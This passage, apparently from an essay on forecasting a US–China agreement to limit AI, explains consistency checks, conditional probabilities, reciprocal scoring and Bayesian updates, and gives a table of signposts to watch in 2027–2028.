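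Scott Bessent said before the summit that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times. Suppose someone had turned this into an 80% forecast that the leaders would agree to keep people in charge of major military decisions. By Bessent's account they did agree, so the forecast would have scored 0.04. If the question had required written confirmation from both governments, the answer would have been no, and the same forecast would have scored 0.64. Bessent was also predicting a meeting he would attend, and he is the main source for what happened there.

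If China confirms the agreement on military decisions, that would be slight evidence against Chris McGuire's view, reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, written before the 2026 summits, R. David Edelman wrote that the informal diplomacy behind the 2024 nuclear pledge "may well be repeatable" for other technologies. No event could prove that claim wrong. Open Philanthropy similarly found many older long-range forecasts too imprecise to assess.

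### Do the numbers fit together?

A forecaster can check the estimates for contradictions without waiting to see what happens. A limit by 2035 can't be less likely than a limit by 2030, and a verified limit can't be more likely than a limit of any kind.

A small difference between estimates for two dates can also reveal an odd belief. If the chance of a deal by the end of 2030 is 5% and the yearly rate stays constant, the chance by the end of 2035 is 11%. A forecaster who says 6% for the later date is giving a deal only about a 1% chance from 2031 through 2035. That makes sense only for someone who, like Kokotajlo, expects AI to have settled the matter by then. In the long-range study, forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years usually raised their estimates too little for later dates.

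Another test is to divide the future into periods and ask about each separately. Suppose a forecaster gives these answers for when the first limit will take effect:

| Period | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 2% |
| 2029–2030 | 4% |
| 2031–2035 | 9% |
| Not by the end of 2035 | 92% |
| Total | 107% |

The total has to be 100%, so at least one answer is wrong. She could shrink all the answers in proportion, but it is better to find the one with the weakest reasoning.

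Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested this idea on an AI forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). For each question, they generated related ones, such as the opposite event and stricter or looser versions, and collected the forecaster's probability and reasoning for each. They then trained a second model to read all the answers and reasoning and reconcile the probabilities. Contradictions fell by 82–90%, and the average Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Adjusting the probabilities to the nearest consistent set, without considering the reasoning, improved the score by only 2.8%. When an untrained model did the reconciling, it removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and finding a contradiction is useful mainly because the forecaster then re-examines the evidence.

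Conditional questions provide a further test. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of a deadly AI accident by 2030, a 20% chance of a deal by 2035 if there is one, and a 4% chance if there isn't. Her overall probability has to be

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.08

or 8%. If she has already published 5%, she has to change something.

A conditional forecast doesn't show what causes a deal. A forecast that a deal is much more likely if both governments fund monitoring research could be correct even if the funding has no effect, because governments that already want a deal are more likely to fund the research. To test whether AI forecasters can distinguish causation from correlation, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an earlier position, change one thing and play on. Real negotiations can't be rerun this way, so claims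 about what causes a real deal will always depend partly on argument.

### Scoring people against each other

When the answer to a question is years away, forecasters can predict what other skilled forecasters will say. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, an organiser sets up two separate panels and pays each forecaster according to how close their estimate is to the other panel's median. If that median is 6%, an estimate of 5% has a squared error of 0.0001 and an estimate of 20% has a squared error of 0.0196. Since the panels can't talk to each other, the best strategy is usually to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence.

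This catches carelessness and wishful thinking, but not a mistake everyone shares. If both panels underestimate AI progress, they will reward each other for it. In the long-range study, nuclear experts thought a nuclear war within ten years was less likely than other people did, and they scored better because none had broken out by 2007.

Adversarial review is a better way to expose shared assumptions. Tetlock and colleagues propose that each side first restate the other's case to the other's satisfaction. The two sides then agree on tests in advance and write down how much each possible result would change their views, so that neither can explain away an unwelcome result.

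The reasons behind an estimate matter as well as the number. For example, two forecasters in 1997 could both have given North Korea an 18% chance of having a nuclear weapon within ten years, but for different reasons. One could have given the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other could have given it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each would have been right about one half of the question. If each had persuaded the other on that half, both would have put the two chances at 90%, which gives an overall estimate of 81%.

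Two people could both put the chance of an AI deal at 5% but disagree about the steps leading to it, and comparing only their final estimates would hide this. One might think leaders have a 50% chance of becoming frightened enough to consider a deal and a 10% chance of then agreeing, while the other puts these chances at 10% and 50%. If both higher figures are right, the chance of a deal is 25%, and if both lower figures are right, it is 1%.

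### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

A forecaster can also commit now to how she will revise her estimate after particular events. The table starts from a 10% chance that an agreed limit of any kind takes effect by the end of 2035, based on the history of first deals between nuclear rivals. The other percentages are illustrative judgements. The second and third columns give the chance of each event if a limit will take effect by then and if it won't.

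| Event and deadline | If a limit is coming | If not | New estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks continue after the trade truce expires in January (30 June 2027) | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Both governments publish the same definition of a reportable AI incident (31 December 2027) | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| The US requires companies to report the compute in large training runs (31 December 2027) | 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
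| China's party congress calls for slowing AI development (31 December 2027) | 15% | 3% | 36% | 9% |
| An AI accident kills at least 100 people in either country (30 June 2028) | 30% | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| American and Chinese engineers jointly test monitoring devices in a working data centre (30 June 2028) | 25% | 4% | 41% | 8% |
| The winner of the US presidential election has promised to seek a limit with China (7 November 2028) | 35% | 8% | 33% | 7% |
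| Either government formally offers the other a numerical cap (31 December 2028) | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |

The last row shows how the calculation works. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a limit, *L*, after an offer, *O*:

P(*L* given *O*) = P(*O* given *L*) × P(*L*) / P(*O*)

There are two ways for an offer to come about. A limit is on its way and someone makes an offer (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), or no limit is coming and someone makes an offer anyway (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The total chance of an offer, P(*O*), is therefore 0.13, and

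P(*L* given *O*) = 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.31

or 31%. If no offer comes, the new estimate is 0.06 / 0.87, or 7%. The historical record provides a rough check on the 31%. At 5.4% a year, an open proposal has a 32% chance of success over the seven years from 2029 to 2035.

The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.13 × 31% + 0.87 × 7%, which rounds to the original 10%. The same must hold for every row, because a forecaster who expects the next two years to raise her estimate should raise it now.

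Some of these events are weaker evidence than they look. Continued talks would barely change the estimate, though their collapse would halve it. A shared definition of an incident would show only that the channel agreed in September was starting to work. Before Shenzhen, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent hadn't said whether the channel was working. The accident row shows only a modest change because governments might blame each other. The party congress would count as evidence only if it called for a slower pace, since Xi already says that AI should stay under human control.

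The rows also overlap, so a forecaster can't just apply one after another. Starting from 10%, a joint test and an offer of a cap would together raise the estimate to 74% if the two were independent. But a government that had proposed a cap would probably want to test the devices for checking it, so the test would add much less once the offer had been made. A figure nearer 50% would be easier to defend.

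The estimate should also fall as time passes without a deal. If the yearly chance is constant, the 10% drops to about 8% after two years without one, because only seven years remain.

Each row also implies a forecast that someone can score soon, such as the 13% chance of an offer by the end of 2028. A forecaster who filled in this table would have eight scores by January 2029. That is too few to prove much, especially since the events are related, but enough to show whether she had been badly wrong about the two governments. Kokotajlo and Dave Friedman could each fill in the same table today, and the rows where they differed most would be the best ones to watch.
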